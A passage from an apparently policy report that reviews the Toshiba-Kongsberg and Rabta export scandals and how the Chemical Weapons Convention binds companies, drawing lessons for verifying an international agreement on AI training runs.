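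Norway also ran out of time to charge most of its suspects. Its police began investigating in February 1987, and the two-year limit for prosecuting export offences ran out in early June. By then they had charged one of their eight suspects, a sales manager accused of giving false information to the licensing authorities.

Administrative penalties cost the companies more than the courts' penalties did. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 communist countries for a year, and King's College London put the lost business at more than $100 million. Japan also barred C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to those countries for three months, and Wako Koeki received a warning letter. Toshiba Machine's president resigned in May, and the chairman and president of its parent, Toshiba Corporation, resigned on 1 July. Kongsberg's trading company closed down.

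Japan's parliament changed the law on 4 September 1987, five months after the second investigation began. The new law allowed MITI to restrict exports for the sake of international peace and security, which removed the problem that the 1969 ruling had raised. It also made attempted violations a crime, raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and extended the time limit for prosecution to match. MITI had to share what had been its sole authority over export controls, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan moves swiftly to tighten control of technology transfers*. Its licensing staff grew from 40 to 103 within about a year, and it began to require the original sales contract with each application. The Norwegian government proposed a ten-year time limit for prosecution, prison terms of up to five years, and penalties for negligent as well as deliberate violations.

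The Japanese reforms had visible results. Nomos counted at least five further cases that ended in criminal penalties by 1990. In one, the police started the investigation and took it to MITI, which in the past had usually been the only agency to uncover violations. By 1990, however, the Berlin Wall had fallen and CoCom's members were debating how much of the embargo to keep.

### Punishing the parent company

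Many members of the US Congress thought the Japanese and Norwegian penalties were too weak. In June 1987 the Senate backed an amendment by Senator Jake Garn that would have banned imports from Toshiba, Kongsberg and their parent and sister companies for two to five years. Toshiba Corporation sold billions of dollars of goods a year in the United States, and many American manufacturers used its parts. AT&T, IBM, General Electric and others lobbied against the ban.

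The trade act that President Reagan signed in August 1988 was milder. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. It also barred their parent companies from US government contracts for three years, with exceptions for essential defence goods and some existing business.

Toshiba Corporation owned only about half of Toshiba Machine. The parent's own inquiry concluded that the company had not known of the sale, and Wrubel found no evidence that it had. King's College London notes, however, that investigators disputed Toshiba's claim that few employees knew. There is still a case for punishing a parent that did not know, because Toshiba Corporation could appoint and dismiss the subsidiary's managers and had far more to lose in the United States than its subsidiary. In 1987 Toshiba Corporation set up an internal programme for checking strategic exports,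 which the papers from the Office of Management and Budget called the first of its kind in Japan.

The incentive for governments was less clear. In the same papers, the Reagan administration argued that mandatory sanctions would invite retaliation and discourage allies from cooperating on export controls. Events in 1987 partly contradict this. Japan rewrote its law about two months after the Senate vote, while sanctions were still only a threat. When CoCom's members tightened their rules in January 1988, officials hoped this would dissuade Congress from imposing sanctions, according to Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*.

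Congress imposed the sanctions anyway, although in a weaker form. The sections that punished Toshiba and Kongsberg did not name any of the French, British, Italian or West German firms in the Norwegian police report. Another government could reasonably have concluded that investigating a major exporter thoroughly and publishing the result might bring American penalties on a large part of its own industry, and that closing the case quietly was safer as long as nobody else had the evidence. Lighter penalties for companies whose own governments had found and reported the violation would have given officials a stronger reason to investigate.

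### How much the machines helped Soviet submarines

American officials said the harm was enormous. By one Pentagon estimate, the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to offset this. A senior official said the transfer had made Soviet submarines at least ten times quieter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Norwegian Calls Soviet Arms Bid ‘a Good Deal’*. King's College London found estimates of the damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide a range for any one estimate to be reliable.

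The dates count against the larger claims, because the new machines arrived too late to have started the trend toward quieter Soviet submarines. Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983, and the five-axis machines started work in late 1984. The Victor III submarines, which entered service at the end of the 1970s, were already much quieter than earlier classes. Propellers are also only one source of a submarine's noise, and Soviet designers had been reducing the noise of the machinery inside the hull. The new machines may still have improved the propellers of later submarines, or replacement propellers for older ones.

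Wrubel reported that American officials first believed the nine-axis machines made submarine propellers, but later believed that the five-axis machines did and that the larger ones made propellers for aircraft carriers. The Tokyo court said there was no proof that the sale had harmed international peace and security, although it probably had little access to American naval intelligence.

The earlier quieting does not clear CoCom of blame. The machines in the Norwegian police report reached the Soviet Union from 1974 onwards, and the police believed they too had helped to make silent propellers. If that is right, other allied companies did some of the damage that Congress attributed to Toshiba Machine.

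### Good intentions and a closed file

Japan and Norway did not want to strengthen the Soviet navy, which operated close to both their coasts, so their original failure was involuntary defection. Japan's conduct after December 1985 is harder to excuse, because the government had a specific allegation from someone who had worked on the sale and accepted a denial from the companies he accused. By then the government's ignorance was partly its own choice, though that does not make the sale a deliberate breach by Japan.

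Japan's handful of prosecutions before 1987 was poor evidence that its exporters obeyed the rules, because officials found more violations once they started to check. In September 1987 the trade minister told parliament that Japan was investigating "several cases" of suspected sales to the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). A government that reports some violations may therefore be a safer partner than one that reports none, if the second has few inspectors and believes what companies write on their forms. Violations of an AI agreement could go unnoticed in the same way if officials asked each laboratory how large its training runs were and did not check the answers.

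The United States had unusual advantages in this case. It was Japan's main military protector and one of Toshiba's largest markets, and it had an informant and its own intelligence. Even so, 16 months passed between Kumagai's letter and the police raids, long enough for an AI laboratory to complete four consecutive 100-day training runs.

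## Imhausen-Chemie and the Rabta plant: a government that was warned and denied it

Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemical company, did much of its work on a Libyan poison gas factory without needing an export licence, whereas Toshiba Machine needed false papers to get its machines out of Japan. The factory stood near Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, and Libya called it a medicine plant. German officials received a tip in 1985 that named the company and the country. When the affair became public at the start of 1989, the West German government insisted that it had no evidence of poison gas production at Rabta. Within weeks it sent parliament a list of the warnings it had received.

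West Germany had promised more than most states. In 1954 it had renounced making, passing on or using chemical weapons, and it was the only country that let an international authority regularly inspect its chemical industry. The federal government stressed both points in its report to the Bundestag, the West German parliament, on 15 February (Bundesregierung, 1989). But the inspectors were looking for weapons made in West Germany, so they had little chance of finding drawings for a factory in Africa. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which later banned such plants, was still under negotiation.

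### A medicine factory for Hong Kong

In November 1984 Imhausen signed a contract with Pen Tsao, an affiliated company in Hong Kong, to supply know-how for a plant that would make fine chemicals and pharmaceutical ingredients. Pen Tsao paid most of the 32.4 million mark price. The plans were really for "Pharma 150", the chemical part of the complex at Rabta.

Imhausen and its branches took a leading part in planning all 30 of Pharma 150's buildings, according to the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. IBI, a Frankfurt firm, handled the payments and bought even the small parts. The BND also heard that shippers had addressed equipment to Hong Kong and relabelled it for Libya at sea, though customs investigators could not confirm this. The Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Confirms Libya Poison Gas Plant* reported that, according to a Belgian prosecutor, the owner of a shipping company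 had admitted sending Libya the materials for a complete chemical plant. American officials named suppliers in seven other countries, including Britain, Japan and East Germany.

Some of the plans came from Salzgitter, a steel and engineering group that the state owned until its sale to Preussag in 1989/90, according to Salzgitter AG's *Timeline in the history of the Salzgitter plant*. The magazine Stern reported that an Imhausen manager had told investigators his firm gave Salzgitter precise instructions for the Libyan complex. According to Stern's account in the Los Angeles Times (1989), officials of the two companies agreed on complete secrecy, and the code name Pharma 150 replaced Salzgitter's logo on the plans. The BND's own examination partly supports this, because it found the spaces for company names on the plans empty. A later question in the Bundestag described it as proven that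 40 Salzgitter employees had worked on the planning for two years, but that figure came from the government's critics.

American officials said the plant would make mustard gas and the nerve agent sarin. The BND reached a similar view from the drawings, which included safety features that a medicine factory would not need. Plans for a neighbouring metalworks showed hollow casings, probably for shells and bombs. When Libya gave up its chemical weapons in 2004, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas and ingredients for sarin.

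### The warnings

The BND first reported in April 1980 that Libya wanted to develop a chemical weapons plant with help from unnamed East and West German experts. It thought the project might be an ordinary chemical factory and ruled out deliberate involvement by German companies. For the next six years its reports placed the suspected plants at sites other than Rabta, which the government's chronology first mentions in June 1987. JTA's *W Germany Confesses Now Says It Knew of Gas Plant in 1980* therefore overstated what Bonn knew in saying that it had been aware of Rabta, and of German companies helping there, since 1980.

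In July 1985, the West German embassy in Moscow sent a much more specific warning. It reported that Imhausen had agreed in Hong Kong to supply a pharmaceutical project and that a German state-owned group was involved. Specialists on the project doubted that it was for Hong Kong, because the customer kept the site secret and had asked for glass pipes instead of steel. The embassy's source mentioned Libya as the real destination.

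The foreign ministry passed the message to the economics ministry and the BND. The licensing office found that Imhausen had not applied for any export licences. The BND replied on 19 July that it had no information, that many German firms could build such a plant, and that glass pipes did not indicate poison gas. The inquiry ended two weeks after the message arrived. The chronology does not record anyone questioning Imhausen or any state-owned company, or referring the matter to customs investigators.

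In August 1987 the BND concluded from satellite images that the new complex at Rabta was very probably a chemical weapons plant. Its information about German companies was poorer. In January 1988 the embassy in Tripoli passed on a claim that German firms were taking part, but the next day the BND's information was that no West German firm had helped to build the plant.

The US embassy named Imhausen in a paper of 18 May 1988. The finance ministry, which supervised customs, ordered an audit of another company named in the paper and suspected of helping Libya refuel aircraft in flight. It did not order an audit of Imhausen because the paper gave too little detail about the goods. Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher's officials did not send him a memo about this until January 1989. In July 1988 a friendly intelligence service named Imhausen, IBI and Pen Tsao, and customs investigators began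 covert inquiries.

Chancellor Helmut Kohl first received a summary of the intelligence, which mentioned Imhausen, on 20 October 1988. He therefore already knew of the suspicion when he and Genscher met Secretary of State George Shultz in Washington on 15 November and CIA Director William Webster briefed them on the German companies. Kohl promised a quick investigation and, if necessary, stricter laws.

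### What Bonn denied

The New York Times published the American accusations on 1 January 1989. Imhausen denied any involvement. The government also denied knowing of any German role before 1988, according to JTA.

In advice prepared for Genscher's visit to Washington, the foreign ministry suggested telling the Americans that there was no sign of Germans having broken export law. It added that Bonn had no firm knowledge of Germans working at the plant and could not stop them in any case. The statement about export law was accurate as far as investigators then knew, but the law covered so little that a company could have helped a great deal without breaking it. Foreign listeners could easily take the statement to mean that no German had helped.

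The claim to have no evidence of poison gas is harder to defend. The BND had sent its August 1987 assessment of Rabta to the government's press office, among others, and the press office received a report on Imhausen's part in the project in October 1988. Whoever briefed journalists in January may not have read these reports, but the government could not reasonably deny having them.

The West German government said it was cautious because publicity might have ruined the covert inquiry and because officials should not condemn a company on mere suspicion. Both are good reasons for refusing to comment, but neither justifies a false statement. It is also not clear that the secrecy helped the investigation, since the BND had heard that Imhausen's staff moved documents abroad in the spring of 1988, after an American newspaper wrote about Libya's chemical weapons.

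The finance ministry ordered an audit of Imhausen on 29 December 1988 because it expected press reports to make further covert work useless. After a few days the auditors reported no sign of illegal exports to Libya. Finance Minister Gerhard Stoltenberg nevertheless conceded in January that part of the Rabta plant could probably produce poison gas, the Los Angeles Times reported. Prosecutors opened a formal investigation on 13 January. On 25 January, three and a half years after the Moscow message, they searched the company and other premises and took away about 75 boxes of papers.

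The February report quoted secret BND reports at length. Wolfgang Schäuble, the minister in charge of Kohl's office, told the Bundestag that this was unique in the country's parliamentary history. The report also defended the government, maintaining that officials had pursued every suspicion, which is hard to reconcile with how they treated the message from Moscow.

### Why the law did not stop the company

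West Germany's controls on chemical equipment were strict for their time. Since August 1984, exporters had needed a licence to send Libya any plant suitable for making highly toxic compounds, even if it was designed for another purpose. The government said no other country had such a rule. But the rule covered equipment, and auditors could trace mostly knowledge to Imhausen. The table compares the law at the time with the changes the government proposed in February 1989.

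| Activity | Law during the building of Rabta | Proposal of February 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting chemical plant equipment to Libya | Licence required from August 1984 | Licence required, with a smaller exemption for low-value contracts |
| Sending plans for such equipment to Libya or Hong Kong | No licence required | Licence required |
| Trading such equipment between two foreign countries | No licence required for Libya | Licence required outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
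| Working on a chemical weapons plant abroad | Legal | A crime, with 2 to 15 years in prison |

An AI agreement could leave the same gap if it controlled chip exports but let engineers plan a prohibited training run for a customer abroad.

Prosecutors had to prove that an illegal export had actually damaged the country's security, its foreign relations or peace between nations. The penalties were light, with a maximum prison sentence of three years and a maximum administrative fine of 500,000 marks, about 1.5% of the price in the Hong Kong contract. However, the authorities could also take a company's net profit.

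Officials also relied on checks of licence applications, which could not reveal this kind of evasion. Between July 1985 and December 1988, ministries asked the licensing office at least four times whether the suspected companies had applied for licences. Each time the office found no application from Imhausen, but a company that was evading the rules, or doing work they did not cover, would not have applied.

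Some agencies did not pass on the information they had. A foreign service asked West Germany's domestic intelligence agency about IBI in 1986 and mentioned a project in Libya. The agency saw no link to terrorism, so it kept no record and told nobody else. In March 1988 customs investigators received a separate tip about IBI, looked it up in the commercial register and soon closed the file. That November the BND held back its report on Imhausen from the licensing office for two weeks because it was preparing a fuller one. It also refused to let prosecutors use some of its information in court, to protect its sources.

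The state also had export records that its customs investigators could not use. Exporters declared the type and destination of their goods, but after clearance the declarations went to the statistical office, which confidentiality rules barred from sharing the data with investigators. West German companies exported about 15 million shipments a year, while customs had 105 foreign trade auditors, who carried out about 1,000 export audits annually. The government admitted that it could probably have acted sooner if it had linked its information better.

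### Five years in prison and stricter laws

In March 1990, prosecutors charged Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, the company's former head, with tax evasion and breaking export law. They said he had played a "decisive role" in planning and building the complex, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). In June, a court in Mannheim sentenced him to five years in prison. The export offence carried at most three years, so a five-year sentence required the tax charges too.

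The government tightened some export rules by decree in 1989, but parliament did not finish the main criminal provisions until November 1990, two years after Kohl's promise in Washington. Japan had moved much faster after the Toshiba case. The German changes went further in one respect, because a German who helped develop or make chemical weapons abroad now faced at least two years in prison, even if the work was legal there. For ordinary export offences, prosecutors now had to prove only that the export could cause harm, not that it had done so.

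By 1992 the country had a separate export office, and customs investigators could tap telephones before a suspected illegal export took place. The government also required companies seeking licences for sensitive goods to name a member of top management who was personally responsible for export control, which made it harder for that manager to blame the sales department.

The new laws did not end the trade. Three Germans allegedly bought Siemens control systems through a network of companies between 1990 and 1993 and delivered them to Libya for another suspected poison gas plant, at Tarhuna. Green members of parliament raised the case in a question printed with the Bundesregierung's *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen* (1996). An earlier Bundestag paper had discussed a suspected unlicensed delivery to Libya of a controller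 from the same product line, so the choice of equipment should not have surprised anyone. But such deliveries were now clearly illegal, whereas Imhausen could legally have sold plans for a whole factory.

### An owner that did not ask

The state owned Salzgitter, but the government did not learn through that ownership what the company's engineers were drawing. The Norwegian state had been no better informed about Kongsberg. An owner normally sees accounts, major investments and senior appointments, and a planning contract for a foreign pharmaceutical plant would hardly stand out among them. The finance ministry managed the state's shares in Salzgitter and also supervised customs, so it had authority over both a planner of the factory and the investigators.

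These cases do not prove that state ownership is useless. They are well known because supervision failed, while a state company that turns down a suspicious order rarely gets written about. After the message from Moscow, ministers could also have used their position as owners to ask the few state-owned groups that designed chemical plants whether they had a contract with Imhausen, but they did not. Salzgitter's managers might have lied, but they would have risked their jobs.

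Part of the state may have known about the work. In 1996 a question was put in the Bundestag about whether a Salzgitter manager had been in contact with the BND over the exports to Rabta, though this is not evidence that he had. If he had, the state would have learned of the work through its intelligence service rather than as Salzgitter's owner, and Bonn's claim of ignorance would look much worse. A state that owned an AI laboratory would face the same problem, because foreign governments would tend to assume it knew what the laboratory was training, even if it had never asked.

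### The price of the denial

A company's breach shows other governments that supervision failed. A government's false denial may do more lasting damage, because others can no longer tell whether officials were ignorant or protecting the company. They then have less reason to believe its next denial, even if it is true.

Bonn's own conduct supports this view. The government published secret intelligence, it said, to remove doubts that it was serious about stopping chemical weapons, although it expected hostile services to learn about the BND's methods. It would probably not have needed to go so far if it had admitted in early January that it had received warnings and was investigating. Suspicion also lasted, and about two years after the scandal Der Spiegel reported that German companies were still helping Libya make poison gas at other sites, according to JTA's *German Companies Still Produce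 Poison Gas at Libyan Plants*.

However, Shultz told Genscher on 7 January that he had full confidence in the German government's seriousness, and the American and Israeli governments later welcomed its planned laws. These assurances come from Bonn's own report, and diplomats are often polite to allies, but they do not suggest a collapse of trust. The damage done by the denial is also difficult to separate from the damage done by the factory. The American columnist William Safire called Rabta "Auschwitz in the sand", and a prompt admission would not have prevented that comparison.

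The United States could also check Bonn's statements against its own intelligence, some of which it had given to Kohl in person. It had good reason to think the German government was slow and embarrassed rather than a partner in the project. A rival without sources inside a foreign AI laboratory would have far less evidence, and a false denial would probably do more damage to the government that issued it.

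## The Chemical Weapons Convention: turning a treaty into duties for companies

While Imhausen was planning the factory at Rabta, no treaty required West Germany to make that work a crime. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, requires all its members to do so. It bans chemical weapons and specifies what laws each government must pass, what information it must collect from chemical companies, and when it must let foreign inspectors into their plants. Few other treaties regulate private industry in such detail, so the Convention is a natural model for an AI agreement.

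### From the treaty to the factory gate

Article VII of the convention requires each member to pass implementing legislation, which is domestic law that turns a state's treaty duties into duties on people and companies. The law must make it a crime for anyone in the country, and for its citizens abroad, to do what the convention forbids states to do. Each member must also set up a national authority, the office that collects company declarations and deals with inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

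A company's duties depend on which chemicals it handles and in what quantities. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to their toxicity, past use in war and commercial value (India's National Authority for the CWC, *Fundamental Provisions*). It also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. The table gives the main thresholds and the share of inspectable sites that inspectors visited in 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

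| Category | Example | Company must declare | Routine inspections apply | Visited in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost any amount | At all declared facilities | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | Above 1 tonne a year | Above 10 tonnes | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 3% |
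| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Above 200 tonnes in most cases | Above 200 tonnes | 3% |

The schedules determine who has to report, but the ban is wider. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill or harm people. The OPCW's director-general repeated this in March 2026, after five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

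### An ink factory under inspection

Suppose an American company uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. Early each year it reports how much it used the previous year to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The US government sends the OPCW a national declaration by 31 March. In the autumn the company also reports how much it expects to use in the coming year.

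When the OPCW selects the factory for a routine inspection, it must tell the US government at least 48 hours before the inspectors arrive, and the government asks the company for its consent. BIS officials escort the inspectors throughout. The company first gives a briefing, which BIS limits to three hours, on its layout, processes and safety rules. The inspectors then tour the site, where they may look at the reactors, waste treatment area, warehouse, laboratories and medical room, according to Singapore Customs' *OPCW Inspection Process*. They compare the company's records with its declaration and may take samples to check for undeclared chemicals. In 2024, inspectors took samples at only six of the 200 industrial sites they inspected. The inspection can last up to four days.

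The inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the company and its government before they leave. Their final report, with the government's comments attached, reaches the director-general within 30 days. If he needs no clarification, he closes the inspection with a letter, according to The Trench's *The OPCW and the industry*.

Most of these reports are undramatic. In 2024 the inspectors recorded no unresolved uncertainties about compliance, although 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 cases they recommended adding information to the declaration, and at three sites they discovered that a declaration error had sent them to a plant they had no right to inspect. So over half the visits led to requests for better paperwork. These checks have some value, because a company has more reason to keep its figures accurate if it knows someone may check them.

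Routine inspections cannot find undeclared factories, so the convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused government cannot veto the inspection, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has ever demanded one. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could face a retaliatory demand.

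### Three years before American companies had to report

The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. The convention gave members 30 days to submit their first declarations. The United States declared its military stockpile on time but could not declare its chemical industry, because no law yet required companies to supply the information.

President Clinton supported implementing legislation, and the Senate passed a bill in May 1997. The House of Representatives then attached the legislation to a bill that would have punished foreign companies for helping Iran's missile programme. Clinton opposed those sanctions and vetoed the combined bill in June 1998. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act as part of a large spending law on 21 October 1998. The Commerce Department published its regulations on 30 December 1999, and companies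 had until the end of March 2000 to submit their first declarations.

For almost three years, the United States had promised to open its chemical industry to inspectors, but its companies had no duty to cooperate. Other members complained that inspectors were visiting their plants while American plants stayed closed. The delay resembles involuntary defection because the president wanted to comply. But Congress is part of the state, so the delay was within the state's control, and an international court would have treated Congress's inaction as an American breach. The delay occurred even though the main American chemical lobby supported the treaty. An AI agreement that the industry opposed could take even longer to bind companies after it took effect, unless the parties arranged for it to take effect only after both had passed the necessary laws and regulations.

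### Why the treaty needed a statute

The convention binds the United States internationally, but it needed an act of Congress to have any force against American citizens. It is not what lawyers call a self-executing treaty, which American courts can enforce as soon as the country joins it.

Medellín v. Texas (2008) showed how much domestic legislation can matter. Police had not told José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, of his right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States must review his conviction and those of some 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The US Supreme Court held that neither the international judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas, because Congress had not turned the obligation into domestic law. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, although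 the president had wanted to keep the country's promise.

A president who signed an agreement to cap AI training would face the same difficulty. If no existing statute let him stop a laboratory's training run, signing the agreement would not give him that power. China's negotiators would therefore learn more about whether the United States could keep its pledge from a draft bill with support in Congress than from the president's firm assurance.

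### Search warrants for foreign inspectors

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if a business refused to admit them. But it also held that inspectors who did not suspect a crime could get a warrant by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan.

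Congress built this distinction into the Implementation Act. Under the U.S. Code, a company may refuse a routine inspection for any reason or none, and the government must then ask a judge for an administrative warrant. An official must state in writing that the site is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure. For Schedule 3 sites and other organic chemical plants, that procedure is random selection weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about the site. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly, and anyone who deliberately obstructs the inspection breaks the law.

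The Act also limits warrants to 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 sites and other organic chemical plants combined, however many such plants the country has. The convention has a similar ceiling for every member.

If a company refuses consent to a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant, so it must show probable cause, meaning evidence that makes a violation reasonably likely. The accusing state may have such evidence but be unwilling to show it to an American judge. Government lawyers also have only five days, because the convention requires 12 hours' notice before the inspectors enter the country and access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The drafters anticipated part of this problem and let a government take account of its constitutional duties on searches, but it must then offer some other way to resolve the suspicion.

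Judges could apply the same distinction to AI. A warrant to visit a data centre that inspectors had picked at random from a declared list should be easy to obtain. A warrant to search an undeclared one would require evidence of a crime, which a rival would probably have gathered by spying.

### A thumb burn in Pennsylvania

The Act's criminal provisions came before the Supreme Court in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. After learning that her husband had made her best friend pregnant, Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, ordered another toxic chemical online, and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and front doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received a six-year prison sentence.

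In Bond v. United States (2014), all nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, but for different reasons. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault of the kind that states normally prosecute. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought the Act did cover Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional to that extent. The majority did not decide whether Congress may use a treaty to take over matters that the Constitution leaves to the states.

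After the ruling, prosecutors can still use the Act for its main purpose, such as charging someone who makes nerve gas. The ruling probably poses little danger to a law on large AI training runs, because Congress could also rely on its power to regulate interstate commerce, and a company that sells a model nationwide is plainly engaged in interstate commerce. A vague ban on harmful uses of AI would be more vulnerable.

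### Exceptions that Congress added

The convention does not let members use reservations to exempt themselves from parts of its articles, but Congress put two exceptions into American law. Samples that inspectors take in the United States may not go to foreign laboratories for analysis, and the president may refuse any inspection that he thinks might threaten national security.

The rule on samples protects companies from industrial espionage but weakens the evidence. The OPCW normally relies on independent laboratories in different countries. If a suspicious sample could be tested only in the United States, an accuser might not believe a result that cleared an American plant. The president's power to refuse an inspection is harder to reconcile with the convention, which gives host governments no such right. No president is known to have used this power, but there have been no challenge inspections,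 so presidents have had little reason to use it.

These exceptions would be more damaging in an AI agreement. Governments see advanced AI as a military asset, so a president could cite national security to refuse almost any inspection of a leading laboratory. A rival would have to read the statute as well as the treaty before relying on an American promise of access.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspections

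American chemical manufacturers were wary of inspections at first because they feared losing trade secrets. Their main lobby, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, spent more than a decade advising the negotiators, and companies let officials rehearse inspections at their plants. The resulting treaty included strict rules on confidential information and thresholds high enough to spare many small businesses. Companies also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas after scandals such as Rabta.

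They had a commercial reason too. From 2000 the convention banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that had not joined. The association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. This threat helped persuade a powerful industry to lobby for the treaty, against senators who thought it unenforceable.

The convention required little of these companies in return. They did not sell nerve gas, so the ban itself cost them nothing, and their compliance costs came mostly from paperwork and occasional inspections. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, the treaty was shallow for industry even if it was deep for armies. A cap on training would restrict a frontier developer's main product, so the developer would need a much larger reward for supporting the cap.

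### How many members have done their part

By July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, 166 of its 193 members had reported implementing laws, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 130 of those had laws covering all the measures the OPCW treats as the minimum. The other 27 members had passed no law or had not reported one, and only nine of them answered that year's request for information. All but one member had a national authority, which is evidently easier to create than a law. Without a law, however, a national authority has little power over a company that ignores its requests.

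Members report the figures on laws themselves, and the OPCW generally keeps a country's old entry if the country sends no update. Some of the countries that lack laws have hardly any chemical industry, so the gap matters little there, but they could still attract a company that wanted to avoid supervision elsewhere.

At the end of 2024, members had 5,502 declarable facilities, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. It carried out 200 in both 2024 and 2025 and plans 210 for 2026, but the director-general warned in March that rising costs and poor security might prevent some of them. At the 2024 rate, an average Schedule 2 site would be inspected every five or six years, and an average plant in the "other" category about once in 32 years.

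Trade records are another weak point. When one member exports a listed chemical to another, both should declare it. The OPCW compared 807 such transfers from 2023 that were above the reporting threshold and found discrepancies in 567 (about 70%). Most of these discrepancies probably come from different ways of counting rather than smuggling, but they would make actual diversion hard to spot. Governments that tried to track AI chips by comparing exporters' and importers' records would likely have the same problem.

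Syria shows how little can be learned from declarations when a government lies. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW has since concluded that the Assad government concealed much of its weapons programme. The new government is cooperating but says it lacks the money and expertise to deal with what remains. In 2025 the OPCW advised Syria's national authority to safeguard 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said a day later that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. The cause may have been disorder, but to an outsider, evidence that disappears just before an inspection looks much like concealment.

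### China's rules came first

China issued its regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, 16 months before the convention took effect. The regulations require official approval to build a plant for the more dangerous chemicals and a special permit to produce them. Only companies that the government has chosen may import or export listed chemicals. American companies can make most Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals without such a permit if they report them.

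The Chinese government thus had its rules ready on time, unlike the American government. But the rules were not severe. The maximum fine for producing controlled chemicals in breach of the regulations was originally 200,000 yuan, though provincial governments could also halt production in serious cases. Hong Kong, which has a separate legal system, did not pass its own implementing law until 2003. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists both China and the United States among the 72 members that met the filing deadline of 31 March 2026.

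### What an AI agreement could borrow

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared the convention with four other security arrangements and concluded that an AI agreement would also need strong verification. They contrasted the chemical convention with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and failed to detect a large secret Soviet programme. They noted that the United States had rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the biological treaty, partly to protect proprietary information. They expected states that saw greater danger in AI to accept more openness about it.

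Most parts of the chemical system have a plausible counterpart in AI:

| Part of the system | Chemicals | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Chemicals grouped by danger | Capabilities grouped by danger, such as hacking or help with biological weapons | Developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it |
| Threshold | Tonnes a year | Operations in a training run | Better methods need fewer operations |
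| Declaration | Yearly report of amounts | Report before each large run, with its location and number of chips | A company could split one run into several |
| Inspector | Chemist who checks records and takes samples | Engineer who checks chip logs and tests models | The evidence contains trade secrets |
| Trade penalty for outsiders | No trade in Schedule 2 chemicals | No advanced chips or rented computing | Outsiders may have their own suppliers |

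The AI industry would clearly be easier to inspect in one respect, because it has few frontier developers. The OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, roughly a year's work for ten people. Ten inspectors could be stationed permanently at the half-dozen leading American AI companies, whereas the OPCW has to spread the same effort across 80 countries. The AI inspectors would need rare technical skills, and the companies could probably offer them much higher salaries.

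### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors can watch workers destroy a company's mustard gas, and the company would have to make more to replace it. But a trained model is a file, so its developer can copy it in hours, delete the original in front of inspectors and keep using the copy. Checks after the event are therefore much less useful for AI than for chemicals. An inspector would need to know about a prohibited training run before it finished, so a yearly declaration of past activities would come too late.

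Computing thresholds would also become outdated. A tonne of thiodiglycol makes no more mustard gas today than it did in 1997, but a given amount of computing could produce a more capable model as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in a little over three years. Many more companies could then afford to train one. The parties could lower the threshold each year, but that would subject more and more companies to inspection.

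The convention's members have been slow to update its schedules. They made their first change in November 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents. According to the British government, Russian agents had used one in the English city of Salisbury 20 months earlier. The change took another seven months to take effect.

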